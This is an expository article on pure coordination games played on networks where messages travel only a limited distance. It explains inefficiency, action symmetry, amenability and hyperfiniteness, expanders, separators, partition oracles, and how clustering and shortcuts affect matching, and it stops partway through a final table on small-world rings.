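# Coordination games on networks with local communication: when neighbours can match actions efficiently

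## The game, the reach of messages and the measure of mismatch

In a coordination game, each player does best by choosing what the others choose. In a pure coordination game, players gain only by matching others, and no action is better in itself. For example, any word for a thing will do as long as the people you talk to use it too. On a network, each player wants to match a particular set of people, called neighbours. When communication is local, players can exchange messages before they choose, but a message travels only a limited number of steps from its sender. Distant parts of a large network therefore tend to end up with different actions, and somewhere between them neighbours fail to match. How many fail depends largely on the shape of the network, and economists and mathematicians have learned a good deal about which shapes keep the number small.

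Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026), in *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, give four everyday examples of coordination: the weekly day of rest, the standard for electrical plugs, the side of the street to drive on, and the term for a new concept or object. The Soviet Union ran something close to an experiment on the day of rest. The Council of People's Commissars' *Continuous Work Week* (1929), a decree of 24 September, introduced a cycle of four days' work and one day's rest, and let workers take the rest day in rotation. Yushmanova (2019), in *Continuous Work Week*, recounts that workers were divided into five groups, each with its own day off. If employers ignored friendships when assigning the groups, two friends had about one chance in five of resting on the same day.

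The decree guaranteed workers at least 72 rest days a year, up from 52 Sundays, but they still complained. "It is no holiday if you have to have it alone," one wrote in a letter to the party newspaper Pravda, quoted in *For 11 Years, the Soviet Union Had No Weekends* (Frost, 2018). The government began to recognise families' requests for a common day off in March 1930. It brought back the seven-day week in June 1940, though by then it also had other reasons, such as worn-out machines and falling productivity. *Time as a Network Good* (Young and Lim, 2014) found a similar pattern in data on more than half a million people. Well-being rose at weekends about as much among the unemployed, who had every day free, as among workers, largely because both groups spent more time with other people then.

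These cases are only partly pure coordination games. For a believer, Sunday was never interchangeable with the third day of a five-day cycle. People were perhaps indifferent between plug designs at the start, but they no longer are. Only a few countries, including South Africa and Paraguay, have adopted plugs based on the international standard, and EVS, in *safety of world plugs and sockets*, attributes this to the equipment people already own. Naming a new thing is the clearest example of a pure coordination game. Suppose there are two possible names, nobody has used either yet, and everyone must soon pick one.

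### The network and the payoff

The players in the game are called agents, and two agents are neighbours if a tie in the network joins them. Ties run both ways, so if i is a neighbour of j, then j is a neighbour of i. An agent's degree is the number of neighbours it has. A path is a sequence of agents in which each is a neighbour of the next, and the distance between two agents is the number of ties on the shortest path between them. The r-neighbourhood of agent i, written B_r(i), contains every agent within distance r of i, including i itself.

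How fast this set grows with r depends heavily on the network. On a ring, where everyone has one neighbour on each side, it has 2r + 1 members, or seven when r = 3. On a network where everyone has ten neighbours and there are no short loops, it has 11 members at r = 1, 101 at r = 2 and 911 at r = 3.

Each agent i chooses an action a_i, which is either −1 or +1 (the two names, say). Its payoff is

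u_i = −Σ |a_i − a_j|,

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of i. A neighbour who chose the same action adds nothing, and a neighbour who chose the other one costs 2. An agent with five neighbours, three of whom say +1, gets −4 from saying +1 and −6 from saying −1. So an agent who knew what its neighbours were about to do would side with the majority of them. Agents at a greater distance do not enter the payoff at all. Hutchcroft and colleagues restrict the game to two actions to keep the notation simple, and state that their results extend to similar games with more.

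The formula treats +1 and −1 symmetrically, and the theory depends heavily on that symmetry. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies a network game in which the actions differ. A safe action always pays zero, while a risky one pays off only if outside conditions are favourable and every neighbour also takes the risk. To take the risk, agents have to be confident about the conditions and about one another's confidence. In the pure coordination game, agents have no conditions to learn about, and their whole task is to break a tie between equivalent options. This difference changes which networks do well. In the pure game, agents on a line can coordinate, and they do so more efficiently than agents on a two-dimensional grid. In the risky game, if the risk is worth taking only at high confidence, agents on a line always play safe, while agents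 on a grid can take the risk together once they observe enough of their surroundings.

To compare networks one needs a single number for how badly neighbours match. Hutchcroft and colleagues take the loss |a_i − a_j| on each tie and average it over all ties. The result is the inefficiency:

I = 2 × (number of mismatched ties) / (number of ties).

The factor of 2 is the payoff penalty for a mismatch. Inefficiency, I, is 0 when every tie joins matching actions and 2 when every tie joins opposite actions. In a ring of ten agents where six in a row use one name and the remaining four use the other, two of the ten ties mismatch, so I = 0.4. When agents act at random, the measure is expected inefficiency, which is twice the expected share of mismatched ties.

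Because the average runs over ties, agents with many neighbours count for more than agents with few. It can also hide clusters of mismatches. In a network of 10,000 agents with ten neighbours each, there are 50,000 ties, and a score of 0.1 means that 2,500 of them are mismatched. These could be scattered across the network or concentrated in one part of it.

### Sending, receiving, acting

The game has three stages. First, all agents send their messages simultaneously. Each can broadcast a public message to everyone in its r-neighbourhood and send a separate private message to any agent in that neighbourhood. Second, each agent reads the messages it received. Third, all agents simultaneously choose their actions and collect their payoffs. The message radius r is the largest number of steps a message can travel before agents choose. Messages can be as long and complicated as the sender likes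 (formally, infinite strings of letters), so distance is the only limit on communication.

Hutchcroft and colleagues offer one round of messages over r steps as a shorthand for conversation in which people talk mostly to those they know and pass news along. Computer scientists have long studied the step-by-step version of this process in the LOCAL model. As Davies-Peck and Zhang (2026) describe it in *Triangle-Free Coloring in LOCAL via Resilient Lovász Local Lemma*, a processor sits at each point of a network. In every round it can exchange messages of any size with its direct neighbours, do unlimited computation and draw fresh random bits. Information moves one step per round, so after r rounds a processor's state depends only on its r-neighbourhood and on the inputs and random bits there.

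The single round of long-range messages gives agents the same scope as r rounds of talk, because each agent can send all its random bits to everyone within r steps, and a recipient who knows the network can work out what r rounds of talk would have led to. The two differ in privacy. In real life, a private message from someone three steps away would pass through two other people, who might read or change it, whereas in the game they can do neither. This difference doesn't affect how well agents could match if they all followed instructions, but it can affect whether they want to follow them.

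A similar limit applies when agents do not talk but play the game repeatedly and watch one another. Hutchcroft and colleagues point out that an agent's action at time t then depends only on agents within t steps. So r can also be read as the number of rounds people have before the choice matters.

A strategy tells an agent what to send and which action to take after each possible set of received messages. A protocol is a full set of strategies, one per agent. Strategies may involve chance, but each agent draws its random numbers independently, and there is no public signal that all agents can observe. A protocol is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing its strategy while all the others keep theirs. The equilibrium condition matters because no authority enforces the protocol, and an agent between two groups may be tempted to follow the wrong group.

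In the simplest equilibrium, every agent ignores its messages and flips a fair coin. Two neighbours then mismatch with probability one half, and doubling this gives an expected inefficiency of 1 on every network. No agent can do better by deviating alone, because each neighbour is equally likely to choose either action, so an agent with d neighbours expects a payoff of −d whatever it does. An inefficiency of 1 is therefore the natural benchmark for a population that has failed to coordinate at all.

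### Why "everyone plays +1" does not count

Two other equilibria, one where all agents play +1 and one where all play −1, need no messages and have zero mismatch. If all the others play +1, an agent gains nothing by playing −1, and vice versa. Under the definitions as stated, these equilibria solve the problem on every network and at every message radius.

Hutchcroft and colleagues set these equilibria aside, because assuming that agents play "all +1" means assuming they have already settled on it over its mirror image, which is the agreement that needs explaining. Economists studied this problem well before it was posed on networks. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied repeated coordination games between players with identical preferences. Such players do not know how their partners will respond to a choice among several equilibria, and this uncertainty limits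 how closely they can coordinate. In some of the examples, players solve the problem by using precedent. An earlier match makes one option stand out, and they keep to it. A brand-new word has no precedent, so agents have to use messages to settle on an option.

Action-symmetry is the formal condition that rules out a prior agreement. A strategy is action-symmetric if it stays the same when the names −1 and +1 are swapped in the messages the agent sends and receives and in the action it takes. For a random strategy, the probabilities must stay the same. "Play the action named in Anna's message" and "play the opposite of the action named in Anna's message" are both action-symmetric. "Always play +1" is not, because the swap turns it into "always play −1". "Play +1 if no message arrives" fails for the same reason, but "flip a fair coin if no message arrives" is action-symmetric. Without messages,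 the only action-symmetric strategy is the fair coin flip.

The protocols under study are action-symmetric, but an agent can still switch to an asymmetric strategy such as "always +1". A protocol is an equilibrium only if no agent gains from such a switch.

If every agent's strategy is action-symmetric, each agent plays +1 with probability exactly one half, because swapping the names of the actions turns every +1 into a −1 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Hutchcroft and colleagues remark that their results require only this consequence, which is a weaker condition than action symmetry. Suppose a sender broadcasts the letter A or B with equal probability, and all listeners take A to mean +1 and B to mean −1. Their strategies are not action-symmetric, because they share a convention about the code, but each listener still plays each action half the time, so the results apply. *Entropy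 Bounds for Local Coordination and Graph Amenability* (Peretz and Kraizberg, 2026) assumes the weaker condition directly, also because every agent could otherwise choose the same predetermined value, which would make agreement trivial.

They also write the measure of mismatch in a form that is easier to use in proofs. When each action is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the covariance of two agents' actions equals the probability that they match minus the probability that they mismatch, or 1 − 2P(a_i ≠ a_j). One minus the covariance is therefore twice the probability of a mismatch, and the average of this quantity over all ties is the expected inefficiency. Low inefficiency thus requires neighbours' actions to be strongly correlated, even though each action on its own is random.

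### How far agreement can reach

Agents can sometimes match perfectly while each remains equally likely to play −1 or +1. Suppose one agent, the leader, is within r steps of every other agent. The leader flips a fair coin and broadcasts the result, and everyone, including the leader, plays it. All neighbours then match, so the inefficiency is 0. No agent gains by deviating, because it would mismatch with all its neighbours. A village could agree on a word this way if one person's news reached everyone by evening.

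In larger networks, two agents more than 2r apart match with probability one half under any protocol, just as they would without communication. Agent i's action depends only on random choices made in B_r(i), by i itself and by the agents whose messages reach it. Likewise, agent j's action depends only on random choices made in B_r(j). If some agent belonged to both sets, it would be within r steps of both i and j, so i and j would be at most 2r apart. When i and j are farther apart than that, the two sets have no member in common, so their actions depend on separate, independent random choices and are themselves independent.

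With many agents this far apart, agreement across the whole network is practically impossible. In a ring of 1,000 agents with message radius r = 3, one can pick 142 agents at least seven steps apart, whose actions are equivalent to independent fair coin flips. The probability that all 142 actions match is 2 in 2^142, which is less than one in 10^42. Even with r = 10, one can pick 47 agents whose actions are independent.

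This disagreement does no harm in itself, because agents care only about matching their neighbours. But along any path between two agents who act differently, the action has to change at least once, and each tie where it changes is a mismatch. On a large network some mismatches are practically unavoidable. A good protocol can at best keep them few, and whether it can depends on how many ties lie in places where the action could change.

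Hutchcroft and colleagues fix a message radius r and a target ε, and ask which networks have an equilibrium with expected inefficiency at most ε. A target of 0.1, for instance, allows an average of 5 mismatched ties in every 100. The answer depends on whether the network is amenable, meaning that cutting only a small share of its ties can split it into communities small enough for a message to span.

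## Testing whether a network splits into small communities

For a given message radius r, a community is a group of agents who all lie within r steps of one particular member. Everyone in a community can hear from that member, so agents can confine mismatches to ties between communities. The test is to find the smallest number of these ties that any division of the whole network into communities can have.

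### Sets with small boundaries

Mathematicians first defined amenability for infinite networks, where it is simpler. The boundary of a finite set F of agents, written ∂F, is the set of ties that join a member of F to an agent outside F. The surface-to-volume ratio of F, |∂F|/|F|, is the number of boundary ties divided by the number of members. On an infinite line, a block of m consecutive agents has one boundary tie at each end, so its ratio is 2/m. On an infinite square grid, an m-by-m square has m boundary ties on each of its four sides, so its ratio is 4m/m², or 4/m. Both ratios approach zero as m grows.

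An infinite network is amenable if it contains finite sets with ratios as close to zero as one likes:

inf |∂F| / |F| = 0,

where F ranges over all non-empty finite sets of agents. The line and the grid are amenable. The infinite binary tree, in which every agent has two children and everyone except the root has a parent, is not. Its first ten levels hold 1,023 agents, but the 512 agents on the tenth level have 1,024 children outside the set.

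Larger sets do no better. A connected set of m agents in a tree has m − 1 ties inside it. If each agent has three neighbours, the set has 3m tie-ends, of which the inside ties use 2(m − 1), leaving m + 2 ties that lead out (m + 1 if the set includes the root, which has only two neighbours). The ratio is therefore above 1 for every finite set.

Amenability was defined for groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetries, before it was applied to networks. According to Hutchcroft and colleagues, John von Neumann introduced it in 1929 to understand the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which finitely many pieces of a solid ball reassemble into two balls of the original size. A group is amenable in his sense exactly when its Cayley graph, the network that represents it, is amenable in the sense above.

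### A definition for finite networks

Every finite network passes this test trivially, because F can contain all the agents. No agent is then outside F, so it has no boundary and its ratio is zero.

Even with the full set ruled out, the condition would require only that some sets in the network have small boundaries relative to their size. Suppose an infinite line is attached to the root of the infinite binary tree. The combined network is amenable because long stretches of the line have boundary-to-size ratios near zero, but the agents in the tree are no easier to divide than before. Since inefficiency is averaged over the whole network, a useful condition has to cover nearly all agents.

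Hutchcroft and colleagues call a finite network (ε, r)-amenable if one can divide all its agents into communities of radius at most r, with at most a share ε of the ties running between different communities. They measure distance in the whole network, so the shortest route between two members of a community may pass through outsiders.

Some communities in such a division may still have large boundaries for their size, but few agents can belong to them. Each cut tie belongs to the boundaries of two communities, so the average surface-to-volume ratio, weighted by the number of members, is twice the number of cut ties divided by the number of agents. This is at most ε times the average degree. If everyone has ten neighbours and ε = 0.01, the average ratio is at most 0.1, so at most a fifth of the agents can belong to communities with a ratio of 0.5 or more.

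A larger r allows larger communities and usually a smaller ε. Once r is large enough for one agent to reach everybody, the whole network is one community and ε is zero. Calling a single finite network "amenable" therefore means little without values for both r and ε. *Hyperfinite graphings and combinatorial optimization* (2017) points out that the word does have a meaning for an infinite family of networks, such as all rings. A family is amenable, or "splits", if for every ε a single r works for all its members, however large they are.

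Mathematicians usually call this property hyperfiniteness. Elek introduced it for sequences of finite networks in *The combinatorial cost* (2006), and Schramm, in *Hyperfinite graph limits* (2007), credits Elek with the name and the first systematic study. Elek also connected it to von Neumann's concept by proving that the finite networks that approximate a group split exactly when the group is amenable.

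Elek and Schramm limit the number of agents in each piece, while Hutchcroft and colleagues limit the radius. If nobody has more than d neighbours, both versions pick out the same families of networks, because a connected piece with k members has radius at most k/2 and a piece of radius r can contain only a limited number of agents. If degrees are unlimited, the two versions can differ. A hub with a million neighbours who don't know one another forms a single community of radius 1, but breaking this star into pieces of ten agents requires cutting nearly all its ties. Coordination by message depends on the radius of a piece rather than the number of agents in it.

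### Expanders and odd regions

Expanders are the opposite extreme from networks that split. Krivelevich (2018), in *Expanders*, defines an α-expander as a network in which every set U of at most half the agents has at least α|U| neighbours outside it. Each of those neighbours adds at least one boundary tie, so the surface-to-volume ratio of every such set is at least α. A large random network in which every agent has the same number of neighbours, three or more, is typically an expander.

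A family of expanders with fixed α and degree d does not split into small communities. If n agents are divided into communities, each with at most half of them, the boundaries of the communities add up to at least αn ties. This sum includes each cut tie twice, so the division cuts at least αn/2 of the dn/2 ties, a share of at least α/d regardless of n.

But a network can be hard to split without being an expander, because one small region with few ties to the rest is enough to prevent expansion. Suppose a chain of 1,000 agents is attached by a single tie at one end to an expander with a million agents. The chain has a surface-to-volume ratio of 1/1,000, so the enlarged network is not even a 0.01-expander. Yet the chain holds only about 0.1% of the agents, and the original million are as hard to divide as before.

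Such regions arise by chance in random networks. In an Erdős–Rényi network, each pair of agents has a tie with the same small probability, independently of all other pairs. If the average degree c is above 1, a large network has one giant connected component. Benjamini, Kozma and Wormald showed in *The mixing time of the giant component of a random graph* that this component consists of an expander core with small attachments. The component also contains chains of agents with only two neighbours each, and the longest have length proportional to log n. A chain of L agents has a ratio of about 2/L, so no fixed α holds as n grows. The giant component is therefore not an expander.

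A random network with average degree c above 1 still does not split into small communities. *Finding and using expanders in locally sparse graphs* (2017) proves that such a network contains a γ-expander on at least γn of its n agents, for some γ that depends on c but not on n. Dividing the network into small communities also divides this expander into fragments, each with at least γ boundary ties per member. The division must therefore cut at least γ²n/2 of the about cn/2 ties, a share of γ²/c. This share may be very small, but it stays the same as the network and r grow, provided the communities remain small relative to the network.

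Real social networks presumably have odd regions too, such as a remote valley or a family that keeps to itself. A definition based on the worst set would classify the whole network by its oddest region, whereas the (ε, r) definition counts each region only in proportion to the ties it contains. Hutchcroft and colleagues prefer the averaged notion for this reason. They note that many models of social networks with long-range shortcuts are also not expanders, yet do not split into small communities.

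### Rings, grids and two kinds of tree

On a long ring, cutting one tie in every 2r + 1 splits the agents into blocks of 2r + 1. The middle agent of a block is r steps from either end, so each block is a community. The share of ties cut is 1/(2r + 1), or slightly more if the length of the ring is not a multiple of 2r + 1, because one block is then shorter.

On a large square grid, with r even, one can use squares of (r + 1) by (r + 1) agents. The middle agent reaches a corner in r/2 steps sideways and r/2 steps up or down, which makes r. Each square has 4(r + 1) boundary ties, half of which one can assign to it and half to its neighbours, so there are 2(r + 1) cuts per square. A grid has two ties per agent, hence 2(r + 1)² per square. Leaving aside the outer edge of the grid, the share is

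2(r + 1) / 2(r + 1)² = 1/(r + 1).

These squares leave part of the message radius unused. The agents within r steps of a given agent on a grid form a diamond, with 2r² + 2r + 1 members. That is nearly twice as many as in the square when r is large, and diamonds also cover the grid without gaps. One might expect them to do better, but they do slightly worse. The edge of a diamond runs diagonally, and most agents on it have two ties leading out, while the four at the tips have three. The boundary is 8r + 4 ties, so there are 4r + 2 cuts per diamond out of 2(2r² + 2r + 1) ties, and the share is

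(2r + 1) / (2r² + 2r + 1).

At r = 10 this is 21/221, or 9.5%, against 9.1% for squares. A hexagon does better than either. Trimming three columns of agents from both the left and right tips of each r = 10 diamond leaves a hexagon with 203 members and 72 boundary ties. These hexagons fit together without gaps and lower the share to 8.9%. All these shapes give a share close to 1/r, so the choice of shape matters much less than the message radius.

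Finite binary trees split extremely well, although the infinite binary tree does not split. In a finite complete binary tree, every branch has the same number of levels. If we count levels from the bottom and cut the ties above every (r + 1)-th level, we are left with small trees of r + 1 levels and 2^(r+1) − 1 agents each. The agent at the top of each small tree can reach all the others in it within r steps. There is about one cut per small tree, so the share of ties cut is about 1/(2^(r+1) − 1). With 12 levels and r = 3, for instance, 4,095 agents form 273 communities of 15. This requires cutting 272 of the 4,094 ties, or 6.6%, which is less than half the share on a ring with the same r.

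The difference comes from the bottom of the finite tree. Just over half the agents in a finite binary tree are leaves, with one neighbour each. A community at the bottom extends down to the leaves, so its only boundary tie is the one at its top. In the example, 256 of the 273 communities are at the bottom. A community in the middle of an infinite tree has ties leading out in every direction.

Every finite tree splits. Elek proves this by choosing centres that are all more than r steps apart until no more can be added. Every agent is then within r steps of some centre and joins the nearest one. The resulting communities are connected, and since a tree has no loops, the number of ties between them is one less than the number of communities. If there are at least two centres, each community contains at least (r + 1)/2 agents, because it includes the nearer half of the path towards another centre.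 The share of ties cut is therefore at most 2/(r + 1).

The finite counterpart of the infinite binary tree is a network that looks like the tree around almost every agent but has no leaves. Giving each of many agents three neighbours at random produces such a network. Short loops are rare in it, so nearly all small communities are trees with m agents and m + 2 boundary ties. If we count half of each boundary tie, each of these communities has 3m/2 ties, of which (m + 2)/2 are cut. The share of ties cut is therefore (m + 2)/(3m), which is always more than a third.

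| Network and communities | Share of ties cut | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ring, blocks | 1/(2r + 1) | 20% | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| Large grid, squares | 1/(r + 1) | 33.3% | 20% | 9.1% |
| Large grid, diamonds | (2r + 1)/(2r² + 2r + 1) | 38.5% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Finite binary tree, small trees | about 1/(2^(r+1) − 1) | 14.3% | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| Large random network, three neighbours each | (m + 2)/(3m) | over 33% | over 33% | over 33% |

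### Planar networks and excluded minors

A network is planar if one can draw it on a flat sheet without any ties crossing. Planar networks can be less regular than a grid, so it is less obvious that they split into small communities. The proof for planar networks of bounded degree uses a theorem that Richard Lipton and Robert Tarjan published in the late 1970s. It states that every planar network of n agents has a separator, which is a set of at most a constant times √n agents whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than two thirds of the agents. For example, removing a middle column from a 1,000 by 1,000 grid takes out only 1,000 of the million agents and splits the grid roughly in half.

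Applying the theorem again to each piece, until none has more than k agents, gives small pieces. When the pieces have about s agents each, there are about n/s of them, and a round removes at most a multiple of √s agents from each, or a multiple of n/√s in total. This total grows geometrically as the pieces shrink, so the sum over all rounds is of the same order as the last round's total, n/√k. Removing an agent cuts at most d ties, so choosing k of order d²/γ² keeps the number of cut ties to at most γn. Levi and Ron state this bound in *A Quasi-Polynomial Time Partition Oracle for Graphs with an Excluded Minor* (2013).

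That bound covers a much wider class than planar networks. A minor of a network is anything one can make from it by deleting agents, deleting ties and merging neighbours into one. No planar network has a minor made up of five agents who are all neighbours of one another. Noga Alon, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas proved in 1990 that, for any fixed h, networks with no such minor of h agents have separators of order h^(3/2)√n, so those of bounded degree split by the same repeated cutting. They conjectured that the right order is h√n. Le (2026), in *A Separator for Minor-Free Graphs Beyond the Flow Barrier*, proved a bound within a factor of √(log h) of that.

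Limiting the size of the pieces limits their radius, which matters for coordination, only indirectly. A connected piece of k agents could be a chain with radius k/2, so the argument from separators only guarantees an r of order 1/γ². Conroy and Filtser (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from Threatening Skeletons*, bound distances directly, without any limit on degrees. They build a random partition in which any two members of a part are at most Δ steps apart in the original network. If the network excludes h mutual neighbours as a minor, the probability that a given tie runs between two parts is at most a constant times (log h)/Δ. At least one of the possible partitions cuts no more ties than the average, so setting Δ = r shows that such a network can be split into communities by cutting a share of its ties of order (log h)/r.

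So in planar networks, as in the grid, the share falls at least as fast as a constant divided by r, however irregular the network is and however many neighbours its best-connected agents have. A 1993 version of this result had h³ in place of log h, and a 2014 version had h. Conroy and Filtser's log h is the best possible.

A bound also holds for networks with no special structure, with log n in place of log h, but it is of little use for coordination. Making (log n)/r small requires r to be well above log n. Krivelevich shows that the longest distance in an expander is of order log n, so with r that large a message can cross the whole expander. If r stays fixed as the network grows, the bound guarantees nothing.

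### Finding a partition when the whole network is known

Given a complete map of the network, a procedure called ball growing can divide it into communities. It starts from any agent and takes in everyone within one step, then two, and so on, until the number of ties leading out is at most ε times the number of ties inside. It then removes this ball as a community and starts again from any remaining agent. Removing each community cuts at most ε times as many ties as the community contains, so the procedure cuts at most a share ε of all ties.

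The radius of the communities depends on how fast neighbourhoods grow. Whenever the procedure does not stop, the next step multiplies the number of ties inside by more than 1 + ε. This cannot go on for long if neighbourhoods grow more slowly than exponentially. On a grid, for example, they grow only in proportion to r². All families with uniformly slow growth therefore split, as Elek notes in *Finite graphs and amenability* (2012). If neighbourhoods grow exponentially, the procedure may take about log(T)/log(1 + ε) steps to stop, where T is the number of ties in the network. With 50,000 ties and ε = 0.1, this is more than 100 steps, far more than it takes to cross most social networks.

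Any partition shows that a network splits at least that well, but a better partition may exist. The second-smallest eigenvalue μ of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix computed from the ties and degrees, limits how much better it can be. Cheeger's inequality, which Krivelevich reviews, implies that every set containing at most half of all tie-ends has at least μ/2 boundary ties per tie-end in the set. Summing over communities shows that any partition in which no community contains more than half the tie-ends must cut at least a share μ/2 of the ties.

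This guarantee is quick to compute but often far too low. In a large random network where everyone has ten neighbours, μ is about 0.4, which guarantees only that splitting the network into small communities requires cutting at least 20% of the ties. Counting boundary ties, as in the tree-like network above, shows that it requires cutting more than 80%. A small μ also doesn't prove that a network splits, because a single odd region, like the chain of 1,000 agents, is enough to make μ small.

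### Sampling a network too large to map

For a very large network, it may be practical to look only at the surroundings of some randomly chosen agents. Benjamini, Schramm and Shapira (2008), in *Every Minor-Closed Property of Sparse Graphs is Testable*, proved that this works when degrees are bounded, which is surprising because splitting is a property of the whole network. Their test picks agents at random and explores the neighbourhood of each up to some radius R, where neither the number of agents nor R depends on the size of the network. It then compares the frequencies of the local patterns it finds with a finite list of frequencies typical of networks that split.

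The proof shows why local patterns are enough for this test. It starts with a network that has a good partition and records how often a small set of agents with given surroundings is one of the pieces. A second network with nearly the same local patterns can then be split by picking small sets at random according to these frequencies and cutting around each one. Covering nearly all agents requires picking sets more often, by a logarithmic factor, than they occur as pieces in the original partition. Apart from that factor, the second network needs about as many cuts as the first.

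Because of that factor, the test leaves a wide gap. If no agent has more than ten neighbours, the test can distinguish networks that break into pieces of at most k agents after 0.01n cuts from networks that need more than 0.33n cuts, but the theorem gives no guarantee for networks in between. The radius R is finite but can be very large, so the result matters more in principle than as a working method.

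A partition oracle goes further and finds the communities themselves. Given any agent, it returns that agent's community after examining a limited number of other agents. The communities it returns for different agents always belong to a single partition, although nobody has computed that partition in advance. Avinatan Hassidim, Jonathan Kelner, Huy Nguyen and Krzysztof Onak introduced the idea in 2009, and *Sublinear-Time Approximation for Graph Frequency Vectors in Hyperfinite Graphs* (Moroie, 2025) describes their procedure step by step.

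To divide the whole network, the procedure goes through the agents in random order. If an agent does not yet have a community, the procedure searches the remaining agents for a connected set around it with at most k members and at most φ boundary ties per member. If there is one, it becomes a community and leaves the network. If not, the agent becomes a community of one. The oracle can find a single agent's community without going through the whole order. Each agent has a random number that fixes its place, and the oracle only works out what happened to nearby agents with earlier places.

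One can estimate the share of ties cut by picking 10,000 ties at random and using the oracle to check whether both ends of each tie get the same community. The standard error is at most half a percentage point, regardless of how many agents the network has.

Each call to the oracle requires a number of queries, each of which reveals one neighbour of one agent. *Reducing the Randomness in Partition Oracles for Bounded Degree Minor-Free Graphs* (Kumar, Lahiri and Seshadhri, 2026) traces how this number has fallen for networks with an excluded minor. For the 2009 oracle, it was d/ε raised to a power that is itself a polynomial in d/ε. Levi and Ron reduced the exponent to log(d/ε), and Kumar, Seshadhri and Stolman reduced it to a constant in *Random walks and forbidden minors III* (2021).

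For families that split but have no excluded minor, oracles remain impractical. According to *Testing Hamiltonicity (and other problems) in Minor-Free Graphs* (2021), the best known bound is of order 2^(d^ρ), where ρ is the size of the pieces when the network is cut much more finely than required. With d = 3 and ρ = 10, this is already 2^59,049.

All these oracles rely on shared randomness to keep their answers consistent. Until 2026 they needed a separate random string for every agent, so just writing the strings down took time proportional to the size of the network. Kumar and colleagues showed that for networks with an excluded minor, a number of random bits proportional to log n is enough. They also proved that some shared randomness is necessary even on a ring, and that no fixed number of random bits suffices if the agents' labels come from a large enough range. They explain that it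 is difficult to agree on which ties to cut. Agents in the coordination game face the same difficulty when nobody assigns them to communities.

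## What clustering and long-range ties change

Researchers who study real social networks usually report the clustering coefficient and seldom compute how many ties a division into communities would cut. An agent's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours who are connected to each other. If someone has four friends, and three of the six pairs of friends know each other, the coefficient is 0.5. A network's coefficient is the average over its agents. Coupechoux and Lelarge (2012), in *How Clustering Affects Epidemics in Random Networks*, also use a version that pools these pairs across the network, which gives more weight to agents with many neighbours. The two versions agree if everyone has the same number of neighbours.

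Clustering, the tendency of a person's friends to know one another, does not determine how well neighbours can match actions. Some networks with no clustering allow nearly perfect matching, and some highly clustered ones do not, even though their groups of mutual friends look like communities. In the examples below, each community copies its own leader's coin flip. Only neighbours in different communities can then mismatch, and they do so half the time, so the inefficiency equals the share of ties that run between communities.

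### A grid has no clustering

On a square grid, no two neighbours of an agent are neighbours of each other, so the clustering coefficient is 0. If the agents are coloured like a chessboard, every tie joins a black agent to a white one. An agent's four neighbours therefore all have the same colour, and no tie joins any two of them.

Yet agents on a large grid, which has no triangles, can match actions arbitrarily well if messages travel far enough. Dividing the grid into square communities cuts a share 1/(r + 1) of the ties, which is just under 1% at r = 100.

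### Tight groups joined like a tree

Coupechoux and Lelarge build highly clustered networks to study how epidemics and new behaviour spread. They start from a large tree-like network in which everyone has d neighbours. They replace each agent with a group of d agents who are all neighbours of one another, and each member takes over one of the original agent's d ties. Everyone in the new network again has d neighbours, d − 1 in the same group and one outside it.

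Each agent has d neighbours, d − 1 in its own group and one outside it, who form d(d − 1)/2 pairs. The (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 pairs within the group are linked, but the outside neighbour is not linked to any of the others. Clustering is therefore (d − 2)/d, and 1/d of all ties run between groups. With d = 10, clustering is 0.8 and only 10% of ties run between groups.

In the clustered network, each group can serve as a community at r = 1, which gives an inefficiency of 0.1. On the grid, even the best division at r = 1 cuts 60% of the ties. But the grid catches up as r grows, because a longer reach barely reduces the clustered network's inefficiency. At r = 2 a community can hold two groups with a tie between them, and if all groups pair up this way, the share of ties cut falls from 10% to 9%.

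Larger communities can do only slightly better. Since the original network has almost no short loops, m connected groups have only m − 1 ties between them. These use 2(m − 1) of the groups' 10m outside tie-ends, which leaves 8m + 2 ties leading out of the community. Counting half of each boundary tie, the community has 50m ties, of which 4m + 1 are cut. The share is

(4m + 1)/(50m) = 8% + 2%/m,

so it stays above 8% however large r is, provided that communities remain small relative to the network. Breaking up groups does not help either, because separating one member from its group cuts nine ties and saves at most one.

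This floor applies when communities copy a leader. Other protocols might do better, but Peretz and Kraizberg prove a bound on how much better. For a floor of 0.08, the bound implies that no protocol in which each agent plays both actions equally often can have an inefficiency below about 0.0086. Increasing r does not remove this limit until messages can span much of the network.

Coupechoux and Lelarge can also adjust the amount of clustering by replacing only some of the original agents with groups. The counting argument above still works, and for d = 10 it gives the following lower bounds.

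| Share of agents replaced by groups | Clustering | Share of ties that any division into small communities must cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | over 80% |
| 10% | 0.42 | over 42% |
| 50% | 0.73 | over 14% |
| 100% | 0.80 | over 8% |

Within this family, more clustering means better coordination, but the gain is fixed. Whether a longer reach can remove the remaining mismatches depends on whether the network is amenable. If one starts from a grid instead and replaces each agent with a group of four, clustering is 0.5 and a quarter of the ties run between groups. Dividing the underlying grid into larger and larger squares then makes the share of mismatched ties as small as one likes.

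### A ring with shortcuts

A small-world network combines high clustering with short distances between most pairs of agents. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz proposed a simple model that starts from a ring and moves one end of some ties to randomly chosen agents. Newman and Watts (1999), in *Scaling and percolation in the small-world network model*, add random ties, called shortcuts, without removing any, so no part of the ring can become disconnected.

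In a large ring where each agent has ties to the two nearest agents on each side, an agent's four neighbours form six pairs. In three of these pairs, the two agents are at most two places apart and are therefore neighbours themselves, so clustering is 0.5. If shortcuts are then added until they make up a share s = 0.01 of all ties, there is about one shortcut end for every 25 agents, and clustering falls only to 0.49.

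To divide this network, cut all the shortcuts and split the ring into segments of 4r + 1 agents. A message moves two places along the ring per step, so the middle agent of a segment can reach both ends in r steps. Each break between segments cuts three ring ties, and there are 2(4r + 1) ring ties per segment. The inefficiency is therefore at most

s + (1 − s) · 3/(2(4r + 1)).

The table gives this bound for s = 0.01. For a very large ring, it also gives the number of agents within r steps of a typical agent, first without shortcuts and then on average with them.

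| r | Inefficiency at most | Agents within r steps, ring only | Agents within r steps, with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.307 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 9 | 9 |
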